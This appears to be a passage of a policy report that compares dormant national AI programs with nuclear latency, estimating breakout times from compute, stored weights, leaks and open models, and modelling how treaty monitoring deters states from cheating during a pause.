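### Power and chip factories

The power and cooling equipment lasts much longer than the chips. The Jean Zay assessment assumes 25 years for the electrical supply equipment and 20 for the cooling system, enough for four or five generations of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City. A state that wanted lasting readiness at low cost could build large halls with strong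 grid connections, rent them to commercial tenants and leave room for more chips. It would then have less to build in a breakout. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

Chip factories matter in a breakout only if the breakout lasts long enough to need new chips. Few states could include such factories in a dormant program. As Stanford HAI points out, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. MacAskill's proposed founders include four countries that supply the chip industry with machines, materials or memory, but none produces leading AI chips on its own. These countries could stockpile chips or threaten to withhold their part of the supply chain.

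China is a partial exception because Huawei designs its own AI chips, but its capacity is still limited. The Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A chip factory also needs steady orders, which pay for new machines and keep its engineers in practice. Commercial demand supplies those orders now and would still do so under a treaty that allowed the sale of AI services.

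### Compute as the fissile material of AI

Chips are physical and scarce, like fissile material. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a leading model. The comparison is weaker for how chips are used and what happens to the product.

| | Separated plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
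|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Thousands of years | About four years in the largest training runs, about ten in all | Unlimited, though newer models overtake them |
| After use in a breakout | Gone | Ready for the next run | Unchanged |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel in a few countries | Daily, in commercial data centers | Daily, in commercial services |
| How to get more | Run a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Buy from a few suppliers | Copy the file |
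| Substitutes | Highly enriched uranium | Better algorithms and data, in part | Other models |

Chips resemble centrifuges more than plutonium because they are machines that make the dangerous product and can make it again. The product is the model's weights, which, unlike any part of a bomb, can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte disk. Removing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a state with a kilogram less, but an inspector who seizes a copy of the weights cannot know whether another exists.

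Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they age. Japan would still have its plutonium if every supplier cut it off. A state cut off from new chips would fall further behind every year, so a consortium that controlled sales could reduce a rival's relative capacity without seizing its existing chips.

Better methods work in the other direction, because they reduce the number of chips a given model requires. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The result shows that a state can partly make up for a shortage of chips, though it doesn't show that the smaller model was as good at everything. The consortium's own research could add to the problem. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to look for ways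 to get the same ability from smaller models, but they warn that such techniques, if released, could make the largest existing models much more capable.

Compute is worth controlling, but it is a poor measure of how close a state is to breakout. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb, and that will still be true in twenty years. An inspector who finds ten thousand H100s learns little about what the state could build without also knowing what algorithms, data and weights it has, and what the same chips can produce changes from year to year.

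### Researchers and unwritten skill

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Under a treaty, many of them would still have commercial work building and adapting models below the training threshold. But a consortium would compete for them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's funding and exclusive access to resources to attract the world's best researchers, and each one it hired would weaken a national program.

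The loss of skill without practice is better documented for nuclear weapons than for AI. For a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national bomb programs. They concluded that written knowledge had never been enough to build a bomb.

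The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, had already given evidence of this. In 1942 its future scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Three years later the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the physics was known at the start, and the staff spent their time on problems such as shaping plutonium, casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, and firing many detonators at almost exactly the same moment.

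Even with the world's fastest computers, nuclear weapon designers in the 1980s still relied on unwritten judgment. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their simulation programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Experienced designers knew which results to trust. One tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

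MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the skill might vanish, and a later government would in a sense have to reinvent the bomb even if it had all the old documents. They had some evidence from a shorter interruption, when the United States stopped nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961. During those years the designers came to trust their simulations more, particularly as some senior staff left. After testing resumed, a test explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons.

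Something similar could happen to a dormant AI program. A run on tens of thousands of chips can fail in ways that seldom appear in small runs, and engineers learn to handle these failures by running large jobs. Developers also use small runs to predict the results of large ones, much as weapons designers used simulations. If a treaty allowed only small runs, a team might become more confident in its predictions while losing the means to check them. Its government could then greatly overestimate how close it was to a working model.

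A high training threshold would reduce this risk, because a national team could still practice on large models. But Scher and colleagues propose the same low limit as MAGIC, 10^24 FLOP, and would also require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP.

AI skill also goes out of date faster than weapons skill because the field changes faster. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the capability a developer carries over from one model to the next loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year (0.5 to 0.7 log points). This measures how much value a developer loses as competitors overtake it in an open market, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about forgetting. A treaty that stopped frontier work outside the consortium would slow the loss relative to other national programs, but not relative to the consortium.

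MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons why lost skill may be only a limited barrier to building nuclear weapons again. A later team would know that a bomb was possible, it could borrow skills from related industries such as nuclear power, and it might succeed with a cruder design. All three reasons apply more strongly to AI. The public has already seen that large models work. Commercial AI uses most of the skills a national AI program needs, whereas nuclear power uses only some of those needed to design a bomb. A state in an emergency may also accept a model well below the frontier.

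### Whether AI systems can preserve the skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that unwritten skill passes from person to person and dies out if nobody takes it up. AI systems that write code and run experiments might preserve some of that skill in a file. In 2025 Scher and colleagues noted that some major technology companies already attributed a substantial fraction of their code to AI. Agents built on current models can also start a training run, read its logs and fix many of the faults they find. A model trained on the records of thousands of experiments may have learned patterns that no engineer could put into a textbook. It would remain available after the engineers retire, and a state can run as many copies as its chips allow. Unlike plutonium, compute could therefore replace some of the engineers a country lacks.

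AI agents may not preserve the most valuable skill, which is the judgment needed for the largest training runs. Companies keep most records of these runs to themselves, so the models that a state can obtain may have learned little from them. An agent can test its forecasts about a huge run only by doing one, so they could mislead a team just as simulations misled weapons designers during the test moratorium. And if agents do all the routine work, fewer people will be able to judge whether the results are right. Agents will probably be better at preserving the ability to write training code and run medium-sized experiments, but nobody has tested this.

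A model belongs to the dormant program only if the state itself holds the weights. If the model runs on the consortium's computers, the consortium can block requests for help with AI research or withdraw access, and would presumably do so in a breakout. Forethought's safeguard against models that automate AI research covers only new training runs. A model trained before the treaty could already have that ability, and its owners could keep a copy.

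### Training data and stored weights

Training data is the easiest part to keep. A collection of text and code takes up little space compared with the machines that use it, and most of it ages slowly, although facts and software change. Companies maintain such collections for their own products. Good data reduces the compute a state needs in a breakout, as the OLMo example suggests, but a limit on training compute does not stop a state from collecting and cleaning data. Permitted models can also write new examples or grade old ones.

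Stored weights can save a state a lot of time, because it can continue training an old model instead of starting over. Enriched reactor fuel is a close parallel, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already been done. A state that downloads a large model gets the results of a training run that someone else paid for. A limit on training compute would have to include the compute already spent on the old model. Otherwise, a state could exceed the limit through several training runs that were each legal.

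Weights do not wear out, but their commercial value falls quickly. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, from February 2024 to October 2026. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Customers on OpenRouter can switch easily, so the figures probably overstate how fast a model loses value for a government that has built its systems around it.

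The loss also depended on the task. In programming, a frontier model lost half its share in nine weeks, while in translation its share did not fall. An old model kept for emergencies could therefore remain useful to a ministry's translators for years, but it would soon be second-rate at programming, the skill a state would most need from it in a breakout.

### How far open-weight models trail

Any state can already obtain a strong model without training one, because several companies publish their models' weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far these models trail the best publicly available proprietary ones. For each open model, Raschka found when a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable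 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed proprietary models by 177 days.

The gap between open and proprietary models used to be much larger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on four benchmarks and gave the open Llama-2-70B a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for the proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

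Other recent measurements give a longer lag than Raschka's. Epoch AI's index shows an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may do better on public tests partly because they were trained on similar material. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released. A range of three to ten months behind the best public models is more realistic than a single figure, and the lag behind the best unreleased models is greater.

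A state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can use a model about three months behind the public frontier, but it does not gain the ability to build the next one. The lag would also grow under a consortium treaty that set a low training threshold. Companies can keep publishing strong open models only while they are allowed to train them, so the best legal open model would stay at roughly the level reached when the treaty took effect. The consortium could keep training, and the lag would then grow by about a day for every day of its progress unless it released weights of its own.

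### The five elements of AI latency under a ban

Under Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan for Europe, each participating country would start with a national center of AI skill and then build five things with the others. They did not design the plan with a ban on frontier training in mind, and a ban would affect the five very differently.

They begin with a flagship program that adapts open-weight models, such as SEA-LION, a Singaporean state program that builds on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Part of this adaptation is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such a program could continue under a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. Under a threshold of 10^24, any further training of a large model might be illegal if inspectors counted the compute used to train the original. The program would also run out of better open models to adapt.

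The plan also calls for high-quality datasets and shared compute so that Europe could do serious training on its own soil. A ban would not affect the datasets. The data centers would keep running because businesses and public services would use them, but the largest training runs they were meant for would be illegal.

The third element Ward-Jackson and McBride call for is people who understand the whole process, from preparing data to testing and deploying a finished model. A ban would leave most of these jobs in place but end very large training runs, and the skill of running them would fade in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

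Governments would also commit to buying some open-source AI and practice switching between suppliers, so that public services could continue if one supplier cut them off. A ban would not affect this ability, because it needs no large training runs. But switching would be less useful if the consortium were the only supplier of the best models and the alternatives were several years old.

The last element is an agreement on when to activate the rest, which Ward-Jackson and McBride compare to Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause. Members of a consortium could legally agree to switch to older or permitted models in a crisis, but not to build a large new model above the threshold without the consortium's permission, unless the treaty let them withdraw first. Europe could therefore keep its protection against a sudden loss of service but would gradually lose the capacity to catch up.

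### When companies own the capacity

Governments own little of what a dormant AI program needs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Skilled researchers and chips are also often in different companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for their compute. A government that took over either one would therefore gain its researchers and model weights but few of the machines it uses.

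Private ownership makes a dormant program cheap, as it did for Japan's plutonium, but the plutonium sat in storage, whereas AI chips are in constant commercial use. A government that requisitioned the chips for a breakout would interrupt services that its hospitals, banks and armed forces might rely on. It would also need legal power over the companies and the cooperation of engineers who could resign.

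The five largest data center owners are all American, so another member of the consortium might have a great deal of compute on its territory but little authority over it. It could seize the buildings, but the owner could withdraw its staff and software and delete the weights. The United States could try to use its authority over the companies to direct their machines in other countries. Ward-Jackson and McBride allow for some private ownership in Europe, suggesting that the company Mistral could be France's national center of skill.

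Under a ban, companies would have good reason to keep the chips that serve paying customers but little reason to keep a team that specializes in enormous training runs. A government that wanted to keep that team together would probably have to pay for it, which would make its intention to hedge easier to see.

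## How long a breakout would take

Analysts of nuclear breakout add the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one bomb to the time it needs to turn that material into a working device. Most published estimates cover only the material, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but outsiders can seldom be sure how far the design work has gone. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, for example, treats breakout as complete once a state has enough material for one device. For uranium, that usually means 25 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in about 28 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

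For a dormant AI program, breakout time is the time needed to assemble chips and train a model. Estimating it is no harder than estimating breakout time for uranium, but the estimate goes out of date faster. It also doesn't account for the progress the consortium makes in the meantime.

### Enriching uranium for one bomb

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) describes separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and the separating power of each. Dividing the SWU needed for a bomb by the SWU a plant performs in a year gives the number of years needed to make the material.

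The enrichment work needed depends heavily on the starting material. The Washington Institute used a spreadsheet by the weapons physicist Richard Garwin to calculate that a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 170.42 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, 63.29 SWU from 3.67 percent fuel, and 17.70 SWU from 19.75 percent material. The table scales these figures to one bomb and assumes a plant that performs 6,000 SWU a year, as in the institute's example. The last row uses Goldston's figures for Iran.

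| Starting material | Share of the work already done | SWU still needed for one bomb | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | None | 4,730 | 288 days |
| Reactor fuel (3.67%) | 63% | 1,760 | 107 days |
| 19.75% uranium | 90% | 490 | 30 days |
| 60% uranium | 99% | 63 | 4 days |

Starting with more highly enriched uranium also reduces the amount to process. For each kilogram of weapon-grade product, this plant would need about 288 kilograms of natural uranium, but only 27 kilograms of reactor fuel or 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent.

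Low-enriched uranium is "stored enrichment work", a phrase that FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) takes from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. A state with less than about 1,000 kilograms of it has to enrich some natural uranium all the way to weapon grade, so a treaty can lengthen breakout time by limiting the stock as well as the centrifuges. The 2015 Iran deal limited both, and raised estimates of Iran's breakout time from two or three months to more than a year, according to the Washington Institute. The United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its program. Albright and Burkhard calculated in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

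Just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Goldston estimates that this stock had taken about 55,330 SWU to make, and that enriching it to 90 percent would have taken only 564 more and given Iran enough for nine bombs. One group of 175 advanced centrifuges could have produced enough for a bomb every 25 days. A plant of that size is much easier to hide than one that starts from natural uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* also points out this risk. The IAEA had been unable to monitor Iran's manufacture of centrifuges since February 2021, so Goldston considered it credible that such a group already existed at an unknown site.

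Turning the enriched gas into metal bomb parts takes one to three weeks by the IAEA's definitions. Building the rest of the device may take much longer if the state has not prepared. The Washington Institute reports that some analysts thought Iran would need two years to assemble a bomb, while others assumed it had already done most of this work. Engineers can design the device and test its explosives before or during enrichment, so a well-prepared state would need only a few more weeks after enrichment to have a bomb.

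### Assembling the chips and training the model

Assembly time depends on what a state already has. If its companies run 100,000 suitable chips at one site, the government might need only days or weeks to clear out the customers' work. If it has the chips but no building, it must build one. The fastest construction so far took about four months, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site. A state without enough electricity may wait much longer, since new power stations need three to five years of planning, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

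Once the chips are running, a short formula gives the training time:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short because they wait for data from memory and one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilization at 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty. The state has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each, roughly that of an H100, and reaches 40 percent utilization. The chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. It would take 386 days at 30 percent utilization and 231 days at 50 percent. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP,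 half the compute of this one.

| Chips (at 40% utilization) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

These times could be too long, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, or roughly 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. An H100 can reach that speed only with low-precision arithmetic. At that speed, the 289-day run would take 116 days. The times could also be too short, because they leave out failed runs and the smaller experiments that come first.

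Better training methods shorten the run without any new chips. If the state can train the same model with a fifth of the computation, the run takes 58 days instead of 289. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result has been falling about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. A fivefold gain takes about 18 months at the central rate, and between 11 and 28 months across the range.

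Progress at this speed also limits how long a training run is worth doing. A run that starts later, with better methods and chips, can finish before a long one that has already begun. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months, close to the length of the run in the example. A government in no hurry could therefore shorten its breakout time by putting off the decision, as long as it still had access to new methods.

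Stored weights can also shorten the run. If a state already has a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and can usefully continue training it, the last 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on the same chips. The time saved is less certain than with uranium, since an old model's design may gain little from more training. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of models made before their treaty to 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do that in about three days, so the limit would allow a state very little use of its old models.

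After training a model, the state still has to test it, adapt it and run many copies of it. These steps correspond to building the nuclear device, but the state can do all of them on the chips it used for training.

### Why a fixed amount of training becomes easier

The time to train a given AI model falls as data centers grow and methods improve. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs a month by December 2025, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so at that rate the Wisconsin site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a week.

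A government that took over its companies' chips could complete a much larger training run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that the United States could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private compute and spent as large a share of its economy as it had on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The consortium's largest member would therefore have little trouble reaching 10^27 FLOP.

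*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) makes the same case as Hausenloy and colleagues for lowering the training threshold over time. At Epoch AI's central rate, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^26 in about two years. The state with 100,000 chips could then reach it in 29 days instead of 289, without buying more chips. A treaty that restricted research would probably slow this decline, but commercial developers would still look for ways to train the models they were allowed to make with less compute.

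### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

The training formula applies to one model of a known size. Gan asks how long one country would need to catch another that has stopped advancing. In Gan's model, a follower starts six months behind a leader and makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so

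follower's speed = a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the fraction that diffusion closes each month.

This example uses round numbers close to Gan's. One unit of capability is a month of the leader's normal progress, so the leader moves one unit a month, and the follower is six units behind. If the follower keeps pace by gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 13 percent a month.

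Now the leader stops. The follower at first still moves at one unit a month, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. When it is three units behind, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, and its total speed falls to 0.6. Just before it draws level it is moving at little more than 0.2, its own research speed. Gan's formula for the whole catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops (δG ÷ a). Here u is 4, so the follower needs ln 5 ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about a year.

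Gan inferred, rather than measured, how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that China was four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan worked backward from a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, and found that diffusion would have to supply about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the simpler version with constant research speeds, a four-month lead gives 94 percent and an eight-month lead gives 58 percent.

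### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

In the full model, both countries pause capability research but keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The gap between their AI models stays the same during the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster.

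A fixed time limit for detecting cheating can therefore become too long even if no one breaks a rule. At the start of the pause, inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret program still find it two months before the follower catches up with the leader. If the follower starts the same program a year into the pause, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors who take ten months find it too late.

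Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to pay for enough monitoring. Each would value the outcome at 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although they would prefer that both pause.

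Monitoring changes this because a government that discovers a secret program in time can restart its own. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because racing, at 1.0, is better for the other government than waiting, at 0.6. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Deterrence.** Cheating must be no more attractive than complying. This requires a detection rate of at least 0.383 ÷ w findings a month, where w is the response window in months. The 0.383 is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5): successful cheating gains 2.2 over a race, and cooperation gains 1.5.
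- **Consent.** Monitoring must cost each government no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of detection rate, so the governments will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). If the leader can restart at once, this window equals the follower's catch-up time.

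| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the pause is worth to either government.

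In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when it would probably miss a secret program. At the start of the pause, the detection rate needed for deterrence gives only a 32 percent chance of discovering such a program within the 12-month window. The follower complies because cheating is a poor bet, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. The most monitoring that both governments would pay for raises the chance of discovery to only 49 percent, and reaching 90 percent would take more than three times as much. These odds may be good enough when the prize is a temporary advantage over a rival, but they offer little safety if a single success could be catastrophic.

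### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents month 18.9 as the result of an example, not as a forecast. The values for survival, strategic control and the cost of monitoring are not based on evidence. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the governments never agree. The agreement ends at month 10.9 if there is a two-month delay in restarting, or if compute doubles every three months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

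The result also depends on how dangerous a race is. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and in Gan's calculation the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

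Gan also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is itself a decisive gain. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen models. But if the leader waits until the pause ends on schedule after 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breakout gains the follower little unless it can use its temporary lead before then.

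The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates. The window shrinks because chips accumulate during a pause, and it still shrinks when Gan varies the other inputs. The AI Futures Project raised a similar concern without the mathematics, comparing compute that an agreement keeps out of AI development to "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress once the agreement ended.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

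A follower that relies on its own research catches up faster than one that mostly copies, because its progress does not slow as the gap closes. Gan tests this by keeping the follower six months behind and varying where its progress comes from.

| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research speed compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
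|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | Never |
| None, with the leader's compute | 100% | 4.4 | Never |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between them possible at the start, because the window they need would fall to 3.45 months.

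If the two countries are equal in capability too, a secret program puts the cheater ahead immediately, so there is no catch-up time to measure. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress, no agreement can hold at Gan's monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

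The main example may underestimate real rivals. Its follower does only as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. According to October 2025 figures from Abecassis and colleagues, China had about 21 percent as much AI compute as the United States, and the other G7 countries together had about 7 percent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China would move at about 46 percent of the American speed and the other G7 countries at about 27 percent. If China were six months behind, it would fall just below the third row of the table, where an agreement lasts less than three months. If the other G7 countries pooled their compute and were also six months behind, they would match the second row. Compute is only a rough guide to research ability, and these countries may use it less well, but a large member of a consortium could probably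 catch a paused leader sooner than the main example implies.

### Catching the consortium and reaching a dangerous capability

The leader in Gan's analysis is paused, but a consortium would keep advancing while its members held back, so a member that broke out would have to catch up with a program that was still improving. Relative and absolute breakout therefore need separate estimates. A relative breakout means catching up with the consortium, while an absolute breakout means reaching a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to automate AI research, however far ahead the consortium is. Nuclear breakout estimates are absolute, because a country's first bomb is just as destructive even if another country has a thousand.

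Gan's model also covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap settles toward (ν − a) ÷ δ. The follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's total progress, because it has nothing left to copy once it catches up. In the main example, the leader stays ahead if it puts just 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

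A consortium would probably be much faster than this minimum. Under Forethought's plan, the project would fund training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. A state with a small program might therefore never achieve a relative breakout. Rodriguez and Cox similarly conclude that, under the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

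A state that fails to keep pace can still reach a dangerous capability. Once the gap in Gan's equation settles, the follower advances at the same rate as the leader. It never catches up, but it reaches each level some months after the leader does.

The next table extends the round-number example to a consortium, which Gan did not do. The state starts 6 units behind the consortium. The dangerous capability is 12 units above the consortium's present level and therefore 18 above the state's. Diffusion here means whatever leaks from the consortium.

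| Consortium's speed | Leaks | State catches the consortium | State reaches the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | As before | Never | 18 months |
| Double | As before | Never | 12 months |
| Normal | Halved | Never | 23 months |
| Normal | None | Never | 90 months |
| Paused | As before | 12 months | 72 months |

When the consortium doubles its speed, its eventual lead more than doubles, from 6 units to 13.5. Yet the state reaches the dangerous capability six months sooner, because it has more to copy. Officials who judged the consortium's safety by its lead over everyone else could therefore mistakenly conclude that the danger had receded.

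If a consortium paused to make its systems safer, it would give up its lead, but others would also take longer to reach the dangerous capability. A state attempting a breakout would catch up with the consortium within a year, but would then have to do the remaining research itself.

The example holds the state's research speed constant, so the longest times in the table are too long if the state keeps adding chips. If its research capacity doubled every year, as in Gan's full model, the 90 months it would need without leaks would fall to about 32. Limits on chips would then matter much more for a state without leaks than for one that can copy most of what it needs.

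A consortium also needs different responses to the two kinds of breakout. It can answer a relative breakout by speeding up, as Gan's leader does when it restarts. Finke uses the same reasoning to recommend four months' notice for leaving an agreement, which would give the signatories time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just obtained the chips for a large run. Speeding up does not stop an absolute breakout, and leaks could even make it faster. The other members would have to halt the training run before it finished. For the state with 100,000 chips already in place, they would have 289 days from the start of the run, or 58 if efficiency improved fivefold.

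Relative breakout still matters for power and wealth. RAND has modeled how economic feedback can turn a country's temporary AI lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. A state that reaches a dangerous capability might therefore remain a minor economic competitor, as North Korea did after it built nuclear weapons.

### How leaks speed up a national program

Advances could spread from a consortium if a state distilled the consortium's models or stole its algorithms. The AI Futures Project names both as ways Chinese companies benefit from American work. Researchers who left the consortium could also take ideas home, and published papers would reach everyone.

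Some of these routes are part of the deal that would make a consortium acceptable. Countries in good standing could try to distill any model that Forethought's plan would let them use. For an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project prefers to make all AI research public, partly because this makes verification easier. But the published research would also shorten an absolute breakout for any state with the chips to use it.

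Gan's results suggest that stopping leaks is worth considerable effort. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for export controls on chips, lengthens it to only 13.3 months. Gan doesn't address what either measure would cost or whether it would work. The advantage of stopping leaks also depends on the follower copying most of its progress, since a more self-reliant follower would be slowed less.

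The equation does not cover the theft of a finished model, which would close the whole gap at once instead of a fraction each month. Forethought's plan would guard against theft by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, two thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. A state that obtained the complete weights anyway would have no training left to do, so its breakout time would be the time it took to copy the files and find enough chips to run the model.

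## What influence latent capacity gives a state

A state that could build a nuclear weapon within months may influence other governments without starting to build one. Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with a 1977 warning from Yugoslavia, in which General Ivan Kukoč threatened to answer an attack with a Yugoslav bomb and a third world war. Kukoč added that whether Yugoslavia had to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

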